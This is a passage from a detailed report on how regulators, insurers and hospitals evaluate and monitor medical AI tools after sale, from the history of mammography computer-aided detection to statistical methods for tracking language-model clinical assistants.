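The FDA argued mainly from experience. It had approved 11 such products since 1998 and knew of three product recalls (a manufacturer's withdrawal or correction of a device) and one report of a problem. Only one recall was in the previous ten years, and it happened because a company had distributed its software without approval. Similar software for CT scans was already in class II and had no recalls. In April 2015, five months before Lehman and colleagues published, the FDA had announced that it was considering the move, and it received no adverse comments.

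A clean safety record is weak evidence that a decision aid is safe, because clinics report a device when it breaks or hurts someone. If a radiologist clears a woman with cancer because computer-aided detection (CAD) marked nothing on her mammogram, the radiologist has no malfunction to report and may never hear about the cancer.

The FDA's proposal cited four publications on CAD's risks, including the Pittsburgh comparison and the 2013 Medicare study, but none of the registry studies of 2007, 2011 and 2015. Staff may still have known of the registry studies, since the agency used the list to identify possible harms, not to estimate benefits. One harm it identified was that radiologists who ignore the prescribed reading order may find fewer cancers, which might help explain the registry results. Its remedy was labelling and training, although CAD already came with instructions on reading order.

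One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use after sale. The agency declined, saying it had not required such studies in nearly 20 years and had seen no sign that they were necessary. This seems inconsistent with its own records, because in February 1999 it accepted R2's protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker. R2 may have volunteered the study, but the FDA could still have asked for the results.

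The move to class II probably did little harm in itself. Premarket approval had not kept ineffective software off the market, and a reader study measures something more useful than a count of prompts on old films does. Declining to collect data after sale was the worse decision, because CAD's history suggests that tests on selected cases do not predict what radiologists do in a clinic.

In January 2021, in the final days of the first Trump administration, the US health department proposed exempting some AI software from 510(k) review. The Biden administration dropped the plan, and officials found no evidence that the department had consulted the FDA, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. NCHR's *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* objects to a later proposal to exempt AI and computer-assisted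 devices, citing the 2015 CAD results as a warning.

### What manufacturers have shown

For most AI products, the public evidence at clearance is thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 903 products that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 97% of them through the 510(k) pathway. Manufacturers reported a clinical study for 505. Twelve of these studies were randomised, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, and 193 used past cases. For the other 259, the public record did not give the design.

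Test sets also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 products cleared up to 2023. The median sample size was 300 where manufacturers gave one, and the median number of sites was four where they named them. Only 4.5% of the records described patients' demographics. If half of 300 test patients have cancer and a tenth of those with cancer belong to a minority group, that group contributes 15 cancers, and one more miss lowers the device's measured sensitivity for the group by almost seven percentage points.

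*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found tests with the intended users for only 8% of 717 radiology products, and prospective tests for 5%. The 8% is less alarming than it looks because many radiology products manage or process images and give no advice on diagnosis, so testing them with users would make less sense. But breast-screening software does give such advice. *Current Insights on AI, Breast Cancer Screening and the FDA* (Hall) describes a Yale review of nine breast-screening products cleared between 2017 and 2021, all on evidence from past cases.

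*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the products authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The method does not fully support the title. The researchers searched the medical literature by product name and took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries, which cannot list a trial that outsiders began after clearance. They acknowledge they may have missed studies. The count is better evidence of how little a buyer can learn from the FDA's files than of how much testing has been done.

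In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of products without a clinical study before sale and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that gap may reflect the type of product, because devices that combine hardware and software had far more recalls than software alone, and the adjusted estimates were very uncertain. Recalls are also a poor guide to benefit, since CAD had hardly any.

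### Software that needs no review

Abulibdeh and colleagues use the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of what can go wrong, but it reached hospitals without FDA review, so stricter clearance would not have stopped it. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it reads that law in non-binding guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

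1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory instrument or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

CAD fails the first condition. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the FDA thinks a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its advice. Most sepsis alerts probably fail for this reason. A language-model assistant that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms and laboratory results can meet all four conditions. Software that advises patients directly is a device, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

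Whether software needs review can depend on the period its predictions cover. Software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can avoid review, but not if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The 2026 revision also loosened the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance required software to offer options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the law. The agency now does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Manufacturers of a general assistant would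 have to judge in advance, for every case a doctor might type in, whether only one recommendation is appropriate.

The condition about checking the basis of a recommendation assumes that professionals who can check the software's advice will do so, which is doubtful. The FDA accurately describes automation bias, including the failure to act when software gives no prompt, but treats it chiefly as a problem of urgency. The radiologists in Taplin's study could see the whole mammogram, and the physicians in the 2026 study of skin conditions had the model's citations, yet the software's errors still seem to have misled both groups. The buyer may therefore be the only one who asks for evidence about the assistants with the widest range of uses.

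### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation, but this can draw on past cases and need not include a randomised trial or patient outcomes. Some products that met the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements, including rules on training data and human oversight. As adopted, these would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

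Sivakumar and colleagues note that approvals of radiology AI have fallen in the EU while published studies of clinical outcomes have become more common. Stricter rules could explain both, though research on outcomes might have grown anyway as the products matured.

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older European directives and let manufacturers certify some diagnostic software themselves. Transitional rules set in 2023 also allow products with European certification to be sold until June 2028 or June 2030, depending on which European law they meet. In British breast screening, the NHS, as the buyer, requires more evidence than the regulations do and is waiting for the EDITH trial's results.

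### The argument for waiting

Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, drew four lessons from CAD, which AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* sets out:

- Doctors respond to software in complex ways that depend on when and how they see its output, so researchers should test it in routine work.
- Payment should depend on better outcomes for patients, such as fewer interval cancers and more detection of invasive cancers with a poor outlook.
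- Regulators should keep evaluating products as the software and the patients change.
- Lawmakers should settle who is liable when a doctor and a program both miss a cancer.

Liability also affects whether evidence changes practice. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit for overruling the software, or for working without it, will keep using it regardless of the study results.

Elmore and Lee do not ask for outcome evidence before sale. The stronger demand, that wide use should wait for such evidence, needs four premises:

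1. Good results on test cases do not reliably carry over to practice.
2. Finding more disease does not reliably make patients healthier.
3. Once a tool is in wide use, evidence against it comes too late or changes nothing.
4. A useless tool in wide use does more harm than a useful one held back.

CAD and the first Epic Sepsis Model strongly support the premise about test cases. The early GPT-4 experiment, in which the model far outscored the doctors using it, also fits. The premise about finding more disease also holds in general, but it is strong for harmless DCIS and tiny adenomas and weak where the extra cancers resemble those that earlier trials showed were worth finding early.

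Evidence gathered after sale came too late for CAD, which clinics kept using after the registry studies. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that radiologists again feel pressure to use and promote technology that has not been proved in whole populations. Guidelines can add to that pressure. In spring 2026 an American cancer network began including AI-derived risk scores in its screening recommendations, according to AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026). But Epic replaced its model within about a year of the Michigan test, and the MASAI, PRISM and EDITH teams all chose products that were already on sale, so wide use does not prevent good trials. No one was required to run such a trial for CAD, and the fee for using it continued without one.

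Whether a useless tool does more harm than a delay is a matter of quantities, and the answer differs from tool to tool.

### The argument against waiting

Topol argues in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* that the MASAI follow-up justifies adopting AI now. If Swedish clinics had waited for that follow-up, they would have adopted AI almost five years after the first woman enrolled. The PRISM trial will not finish until 2030.

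Measuring the effect on deaths would take far longer. Suppose three women in 1,000 die of breast cancer within ten years, and software prevents one in 20 of those deaths. A trial with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about two million women in each group, followed for a decade. No regulator could reasonably require such a trial for software.

Software also changes faster than trials finish, as defenders of CAD often pointed out. Regulators could reasonably require one trial of a way of using the software, such as MASAI's sorting rule, and then require each new version to match the tested one on stored cases. That would be safer than the FDA's present comparisons, because the first product in the chain would have shown a benefit in practice.

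The cost of a trial is a weaker objection for widely used tools than for niche ones. The PRISM trial has $16 million in funding. Trials at that price for all 1,357 authorised products would cost about $22 billion, which is not feasible. But American insurers were paying about $16 million in CAD fees every two weeks, according to the 2015 estimate. Who should pay is a harder problem, because a company that funds a large trial bears the whole cost, while rivals can then seek clearance by matching its product. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors in start-ups reward clearance much more than proof of benefit.

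### Both mistakes in numbers

American facilities reported 42.8 million mammograms a year as of January 2025, according to FDA's *2025 Scorecard Statistics* (2025). The count is approximate, since each facility reports only once every three years. If about 80% are for screening, as in the Consortium's records, there are about 34.2 million screening examinations a year.

One mistake is to adopt a useless tool, such as one that raises recalls by half a percentage point (about the rise in the 2011 registry study) and finds no additional cancers. The other is to hold back a useful tool for three years when it would have found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI.

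| | Useless tool adopted at once | Useful tool held back |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 171,000 needless recalls, with about 24,000 biopsies | 48,000 cancers found later |
| Three years | 514,000 needless recalls, with about 73,000 biopsies | 96,000 cancers found later |

The 96,000 is less than three times 48,000 because a cancer that goes undetected one year is often still there the next, and multiplying by three would count it again. The figure assumes yearly screening and software that finds these cancers two years early. The software would find two years' worth of cancers in the first year, about 48,000, and then only the new ones, about 24,000 a year.

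If the tool is equally likely to be useful or useless, adopting it at once is the better choice for anyone who thinks one late diagnosis is worse than about five needless recalls, as most people probably would. AJMC reports that since January 2026 many American health plans have also had to cover follow-up breast imaging at no charge to the woman, so a needless recall now costs her less.

The result depends on what kind of cancers the extra ones are. Only about a quarter of those in MASAI were invasive and above the lowest grade. If only these matter, the break-even point rises from five needless recalls to 20. If the gain were 4%, as in ScreenTrustCAD, the break-even point would be about 35 even if every cancer counted. American radiologists might also gain less than Swedish ones. Clinics would not all adopt a tool on the same day, which would shrink the figures in both columns.

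How long a useless tool stays in use matters even more. The table assumes that clinics drop it after three years, but Medicare paid separately for CAD for nearly 16 years. Over 16 years, a useless tool would cause 2.7 million needless recalls, and the break-even point would be nearly 30 to one before any allowance for harmless cancers. The case for waiting is therefore strong when a tool will be hard to remove, and much weaker when someone has set a date for removing it if it fails.

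### Between sale and proof

Under conditional approval, a regulator would let a product onto the market based on a reader study, but the permission would lapse unless the manufacturer delivered evidence from clinical practice by a set date. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a version with three stages: tests on diverse past cases before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards.

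Those numbers would be useless for screening, because 500 women would include only two or three cancers and 2,000 would include about ten. Even the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small. A regulator should base the sample size on how often the outcome occurs. It would also have to enforce the condition against a product that thousands of clinics had already bought, which may be difficult given the silence after R2's 1999 study protocol.

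Insurers could also tie payment to evidence. Elmore and Lee suggest "coverage with evidence development", in which an insurer pays for a new tool only while its users collect data on the results, and reviews the results periodically. This would connect decisions about regulation and payment. Shah (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, blames rising costs partly on their separation.

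Medicare could have tested computer-aided detection (CAD) by paying for it only at clinics that switched the software on and off at random. Fenton and colleagues thought 750,000 mammograms would be enough to determine CAD's effect on accuracy, and Medicare paid for CAD on three times that many in 2004 alone. The answer could have come within a year or two, before most clinics had bought a system.

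The approach is less effective now that Medicare has no separate fee to withhold and a language-model assistant can cost a clinic almost nothing. A new payment would give insurers another opportunity, and they should attach the condition from the first day, because clinics that rely on a fee will resist losing it.

A staged rollout with randomisation needs no fee. Every clinic eventually gets the tool, but in random order, as happened with the sepsis alerts in Saudi hospitals. Randomising adds no delay, because the supply of installers and trainers is limited and some clinics would have to wait anyway. A rollout that covered 2% of American screening examinations for one year would include about 685,000 examinations, roughly the size of EDITH. The difficulty is organising it, because American clinics buy for themselves and have no single national service that can assign them, as Britain does.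 A large hospital group or insurer would have to take the lead.

Interval cancers are the best available outcome for such schemes, because they appear within a year or two instead of a decade. But they are rare, at about 0.8 per 1,000 screens in the American registries. A trial would need about 270,000 examinations in each group to have a good chance of confirming a 25% fall, and about 1.3 million to confirm the 12% fall seen in MASAI. A manufacturer cannot run a trial that large before it has sold anything, but the trial could be a condition of staying on the market. A smaller randomised trial of cancer detection, cancer type and recalls could be the condition for routine use.

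## Monitoring after release

Selling a tool first and proving its value later works only if someone measures its effects in use. Most monitoring today checks whether software breaks or gets worse. CAD would have passed that kind of monitoring because, as far as anyone knows, it did neither.

### What can go wrong

Patients and equipment change. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms of this change, which people often group together as "drift".

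- In covariate shift, the inputs look different but mean the same. For example, a clinic buys a new X-ray machine whose images are darker than the ones the software learned from.
- In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.
- In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something else. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics as a precaution, an antibiotic order becomes a weaker sign of infection, and a sepsis model that counts such orders will overestimate the risk.

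A clinic can often notice a change in its images without knowing who has cancer. Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, should give its highest score to about a tenth of examinations. Among 1,000 examinations, the count would usually vary by chance between 80 and 120. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would reach 1,000 examinations in about five weeks. If it counted 150 highest scores among them after replacing a machine, it would know that something had changed, but not whether the software had become less accurate or more women at high risk had started coming.

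The software can also change, through the manufacturer's updates or, for a chatbot, an update to the underlying language model. The way people use it can change as well. For example, radiologists who once read the whole mammogram before looking at the software's marks may start with the marks. Checking the software alone would miss this change, but it would show up in a log of when each radiologist opened the marks and how often the marks changed a decision.

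The tool may also never have helped. Drift monitoring cannot detect this because it compares a tool only with its own past performance. Suppose CAD marked 85% of cancers and put three false prompts on each healthy woman's films in its first year, and did the same in its tenth. Tests for drift would show no change. Finding out whether radiologists do better with the software requires a comparison group of similar women whose mammograms radiologists read without it, preferably in the same months.

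The group screened without the software does not need to be large. A network of clinics that does a million screens a year could randomly choose a tenth of those screens to read without it. That tenth would include about 500 cancers and the rest about 4,500, enough to detect a difference in sensitivity of about five percentage points from one year's screens. If the software works, some women in the smaller group would miss its benefit, but the network can end the comparison once the result is clear.

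### What one clinic can measure

A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year and sees 50 cancers among them can compare a period before some change with a period after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level). For a rate that goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of cases needed in each period is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

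where 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. For a rise in recall from 8% to 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 examinations.

| Change | Needed in each period | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rises from 8% to 10% | 3,200 examinations | 4 months |
| Recall rises from 8.4% to 8.9%, as in the 2011 registry study | 50,000 examinations | 5 years |
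| Sensitivity falls from 85% to 80% | 900 cancers | 18 years |

The clinic would therefore notice a large rise in false alarms within months, but it would take decades to notice a rise in missed cancers. The fall in sensitivity is more serious because it means two or three more women a year leave falsely reassured.

Clinics can monitor missed cancers only by pooling their data. Eighteen clinics of this size would see 900 cancers a year, enough to compare one year with the next. They would also have to link their records to cancer registries, as the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium does for research, and wait a year for the missed cancers to be diagnosed. The Consortium's researchers thought that judging CAD would take about 750,000 mammograms.

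### Adverse-event reports and product recalls

The main American source of information on devices in use is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report to it, and doctors can choose to. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices that the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. Some columns were entirely empty, and the entries in others were often vague or misleading. The reports had no place to record the risks most specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and the patients.

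Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, 826 appeared in neither. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, with half of those recalls coming within 15 months of authorisation. A hospital that relied on these sources would have had no warning about 22 of the 43 recalled devices, although the search matched devices by name and may have missed some reports.

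The most common complaint about the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Reports can therefore reveal some changes in users' behaviour, at least when the result is easy to notice.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of devices cleared by July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or equally that their failures are harder to notice, since a wrong score looks much like a right one. The database also does not record how often doctors used each device, so ten complaints could come from a thousand uses or a million.

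### The FDA's plans

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought views on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The agency acknowledged that tests on past cases "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures hospitals use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer look, and how users' habits affect performance. The questions are sensible, but most concern software that changes, and none covers how to compare patients treated with and without a device. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the request proposed no policy.

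On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper discusses repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

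That exchange is attractive for software that nobody can test exhaustively in advance, but it depends on the monitoring being done after release. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. The new monitoring duties may also need new legal powers. Promised evidence may never arrive, as with R2's 1999 study protocol, which led to no published results.

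FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion that sets no expectations for manufacturers. It drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as competing advice. They came from patients and care providers as well as companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

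ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on health care safety, announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in use. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

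This would be a real advance on MAUDE because staff would look for problems instead of waiting for reports. But the published plans describe only tracking performance and catching faults and bias, and don't mention patients treated without the devices. Twelve months is also short for rare diseases. For mammography, the project would need about 18 clinics of the size in the example, all linked to cancer registries, to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity.

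### Updates agreed in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA before sale which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits software that improves often and gives a manufacturer a reason to act quickly when a product's performance declines.

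A plan that compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. If it allows each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than its predecessor, ten updates could all pass and together lose ten points. Comparing every version with the original, on the same stored cases, prevents this.

Another danger is correcting a decline that never happened. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a prototype that checks image-reading models and retrains any whose performance has dropped by more than 5% on at least one measure. It retrained eight of 18 models, and their scores moved closer to their original levels. But for six of those eight, the "later" images were drawn at random from the same collection as the earlier ones, so no drift had occurred. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that these runs mainly reflect sampling variability. In a hospital, a fixed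 cut-off with no allowance for chance would lead to unnecessary retraining, and each retraining could introduce new errors.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to updates. It requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, monitoring afterwards, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As adopted, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the Commission has proposed delaying them by up to a year. Existing EU device rules already require manufacturers to publish safety notices.

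*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates how hard "substantial" can be to apply. In its example, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients. During an outbreak, the supplier retrains it every night for a month, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays the same, but clinicians no longer recognise the product, and the supplier insists nothing important has changed. A limit on accuracy alone would not settle the dispute, because the explanations the software gives with its results have become useless.

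Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, observes that in 2026 Britain, the EU and the United States all shifted some oversight of medical AI from the approval stage to monitoring during use. He expects patients to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for that monitoring.

### What hospitals and radiologists check

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the research, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored it had no continuous check for drift. The review also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. The accuracy figure is more informative because "monitoring" can mean anything from a weekly audit to keeping a file of complaints.

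The review also describes a COVID-19 model whose area under the ROC curve was about 0.70 over 19 weeks, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when the researchers split the period into quarters. A hospital that looked at only two of those quarters could have concluded that the model was failing or improving.

Dolin and colleagues repeat the widely quoted figure that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after release, citing a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. That review examined gaps in the records of approved devices, so the 9% is best read as the share with a plan on record. Some other manufacturers may monitor their products without having published a plan, but an unpublished plan is not much use to a hospital deciding what to buy.

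Professional bodies can pool data from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects the output of imaging software together with radiologists' reports. Such a registry can quickly show that a product performs differently at one site than at others. But agreement with the radiologist is a poor measure of accuracy when the radiologist has seen the software's answer. If the software misses 20 cancers and the radiologist, reassured, misses 15 of the same ones, the registry will record 15 agreements. The software will therefore appear more accurate as radiologists rely on it more. Linking the registry's data to biopsy results and cancer registries would avoid this.

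### Testing as the cases come in

Few people would want to wait for 900 cancers before checking the results, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If someone applies an ordinary 5% test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, even if nothing has changed.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates are known. Hospitals would first test whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a preset amount. Because confirmed diagnoses are scarce and slow to arrive, they recommend tests that can stop early.

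The classic method of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Suppose the clinics require a sensitivity of 85% and want to know if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. They start with a score of 1 and update it after every confirmed cancer.

1. If the radiologist missed the cancer, they multiply the score by 20/15, or 1.33, because a miss is that much likelier at 80% sensitivity than at 85%.
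2. If the radiologist found it, they multiply by 80/85, or 0.94.
3. If the score reaches 16, they conclude that sensitivity has fallen. If it drops below 0.21, they conclude that it has not. Otherwise they wait for the next cancer.

The limits depend on the error rates the clinics will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the limits are 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21. If the test had not ended before the hundredth cancer, 26 misses by then would trigger the alarm and 12 would end the test with an all-clear. With 13 to 25 misses, the test would continue.

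If true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the test needs about 210 cancers on average, compared with about 340 for a test with a fixed number of cases and the same error rates. Both tests need far fewer than 900 because they compare the clinics with a fixed standard, which has no sampling error, and look only for a fall. One clinic would take about four years to see 210 cancers. Eighteen clinics together would take under three months, but would then have to wait for the missed cancers to be found.

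The method has limits. A clinic that starts a new test after each all-clear has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and about a 40% chance of at least one over ten tests. The 85% standard may also be wrong for a clinic with unusual patients. And a serious problem in a small group may barely change the average. If a tenth of the cancers occur in women of one ethnic group and sensitivity for them falls by 20 points, overall sensitivity falls by only two. Testing each group separately would reveal such a problem, but it requires data on more cancers and produces more false alarms.

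This test detects a decline from a standard, so CAD would have passed it every year as long as radiologists kept missing the same share of cancers as before.

### Monitoring a language-model assistant

A language-model assistant has no single performance measure like sensitivity, and its advice is lost unless someone records it. Monitoring therefore has to begin with a log of what the clinician typed, which parts of the patient's record were available to the model, the version of the model and its instructions, the advice it gave, and whether the clinician followed it. The log must include cases in which the assistant raised no concern, unlike the reviews in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which covered only red alerts.

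Experts can then review a sample. Family physicians in that trial rated 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. By the formula above, detecting a doubling to 8% would require reviewing about 550 alerts in each period. Detecting a rise to 5% would require about 6,700, more than most clinics could ask their doctors to review.

A second language model can help experts find more unsafe advice in the same amount of time. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend "autoraters", models that grade answers against written criteria and preferably come from a different model family than the one they grade. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pieces of advice are unsafe, and an autorater flags 90 of them along with 5% of the safe ones. Experts would find 90 unsafe items by reading the 585 flagged ones, but only about six by reading 585 chosen at random. They should also read a random sample of the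 unflagged items to look for unsafe advice the autorater missed, since the two models may share a blind spot.

Reviewers need to see whole conversations, because each reply might look reasonable on its own. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility that a chatbot starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation goes on. It also notes that an assistant can err by sending too many people to urgent care or too few.

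Good advice does not guarantee healthier patients, so the log also needs links to outcomes such as return visits, hospital admissions and later diagnoses. These outcomes need a comparison group too. By the same formula, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% takes about 11,000 patients with the assistant and as many without it. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, its clinics could enrol that many in about six months if they continued to give AI Consult to some officers and not others. They would need longer in practice, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. The model would probably change during those months, so the result would apply to using whichever version is current, which is what a clinic manager needs to know.

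The tests should also be repeated for each update, with the old and new versions answering the same stored cases. The results should show which mistakes are new as well as the total scores. If the new version corrects 30 old mistakes in 1,000 cases but makes 20 new ones, the total improves by ten, which could be due to chance. Doctors who had learned where the old version was reliable may not expect the 20 new mistakes. The test cases should stay secret, because a model trained on them will score well on them even if it is no better on other cases.

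Many assistants run on a model that another company owns and can change. Running a fixed set of cases through the assistant every night would at least reveal that something had changed. The FDA is considering a confidential file in which the model's owner could describe the model to the agency's reviewers. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to show it is safe and effective.

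A chatbot that people use at home is the hardest to monitor because the company has records of the conversations, the hospital has records of patients' outcomes, and neither can easily connect them. Linking these records for volunteers would help, though volunteers may be more careful than most users.

### Cost, privacy and responsibility

Monitoring costs money, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Little of the cost is computing, since Tzanis and Klontzas's prototype needed only about 20 seconds to check a model. The main expense is establishing the right answers. At five minutes each, 550 expert reviews take about 46 hours, which is a burden for one clinic but less than an hour per clinic when a network of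 50 shares the work. The objection is therefore strong against making every hospital monitor every product, but weak against pooled monitoring of products that many hospitals use.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that privacy rules can prevent anyone from combining data held by separate organisations. Monitors of mammography software need only the numbers of cancers that radiologists found and missed with and without it, so a cancer registry could match the names itself and send back those totals. Chatbot conversations are harder to anonymise because people type identifying details into them, and removing a name may not hide the identity of a patient with an unusual illness. Reviewers inside the hospital could read the conversations and pass on only their ratings.

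There is no agreement on who should do the monitoring. The FDA has asked how to divide the work between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, propose that developers watch for drift and instability while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their own work. This division is reasonable because only the developer knows when the model changed and only the hospital sees how staff use it. But it leaves nobody to find out whether patients would do as well without the tool. Manufacturers have little reason to study this, and a single hospital has too few patients to do so. A regulator, a large insurer or a national health service should take on that task.

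Hospitals also tend to count the doctor as a safeguard. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, doubts that this is enough. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports his example of a clinician glancing at an X-ray that software has interpreted. This follows the rule that a human must look, but the hospital does not know how often such a glance catches a serious error. It could find out by auditing cases in which the software was wrong and counting how many the clinicians corrected.

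### Who can stop a tool

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide before introducing a tool who has the authority to intervene. Someone must be able to overrule the tool for one patient, someone to suspend it across a department, and someone to decide that it is safe to bring back. A hospital can do all this without asking a regulator, but it may hesitate if its doctors fear being sued for working without the software, as radiologists may have feared with CAD. The decision would be easier if a professional society published a statement that working without the software is acceptable.

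Manufacturers and the FDA can take a product off the market, but recalls usually deal with defects and dangers. Software that does what its label describes but helps nobody has no defect to correct. For assistants that fall outside the legal definition of a device, the buyer may be the only one able to act.

An insurer that pays separately for a tool can stop paying if the tool does not help. Medicare no longer pays separately for CAD, and when it did, ending the payment was difficult because Congress had written it into law.

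A tool is easier to stop if everyone has agreed on the terms before the results arrive. An insurer that adopted Elmore and Lee's idea of paying while clinics collect evidence could announce that it would stop paying for new mammography software after three years unless a randomised comparison showed that the software found more invasive cancers, or reduced interval cancers, by a stated margin. The manufacturer would then have a reason to want the study finished on time.
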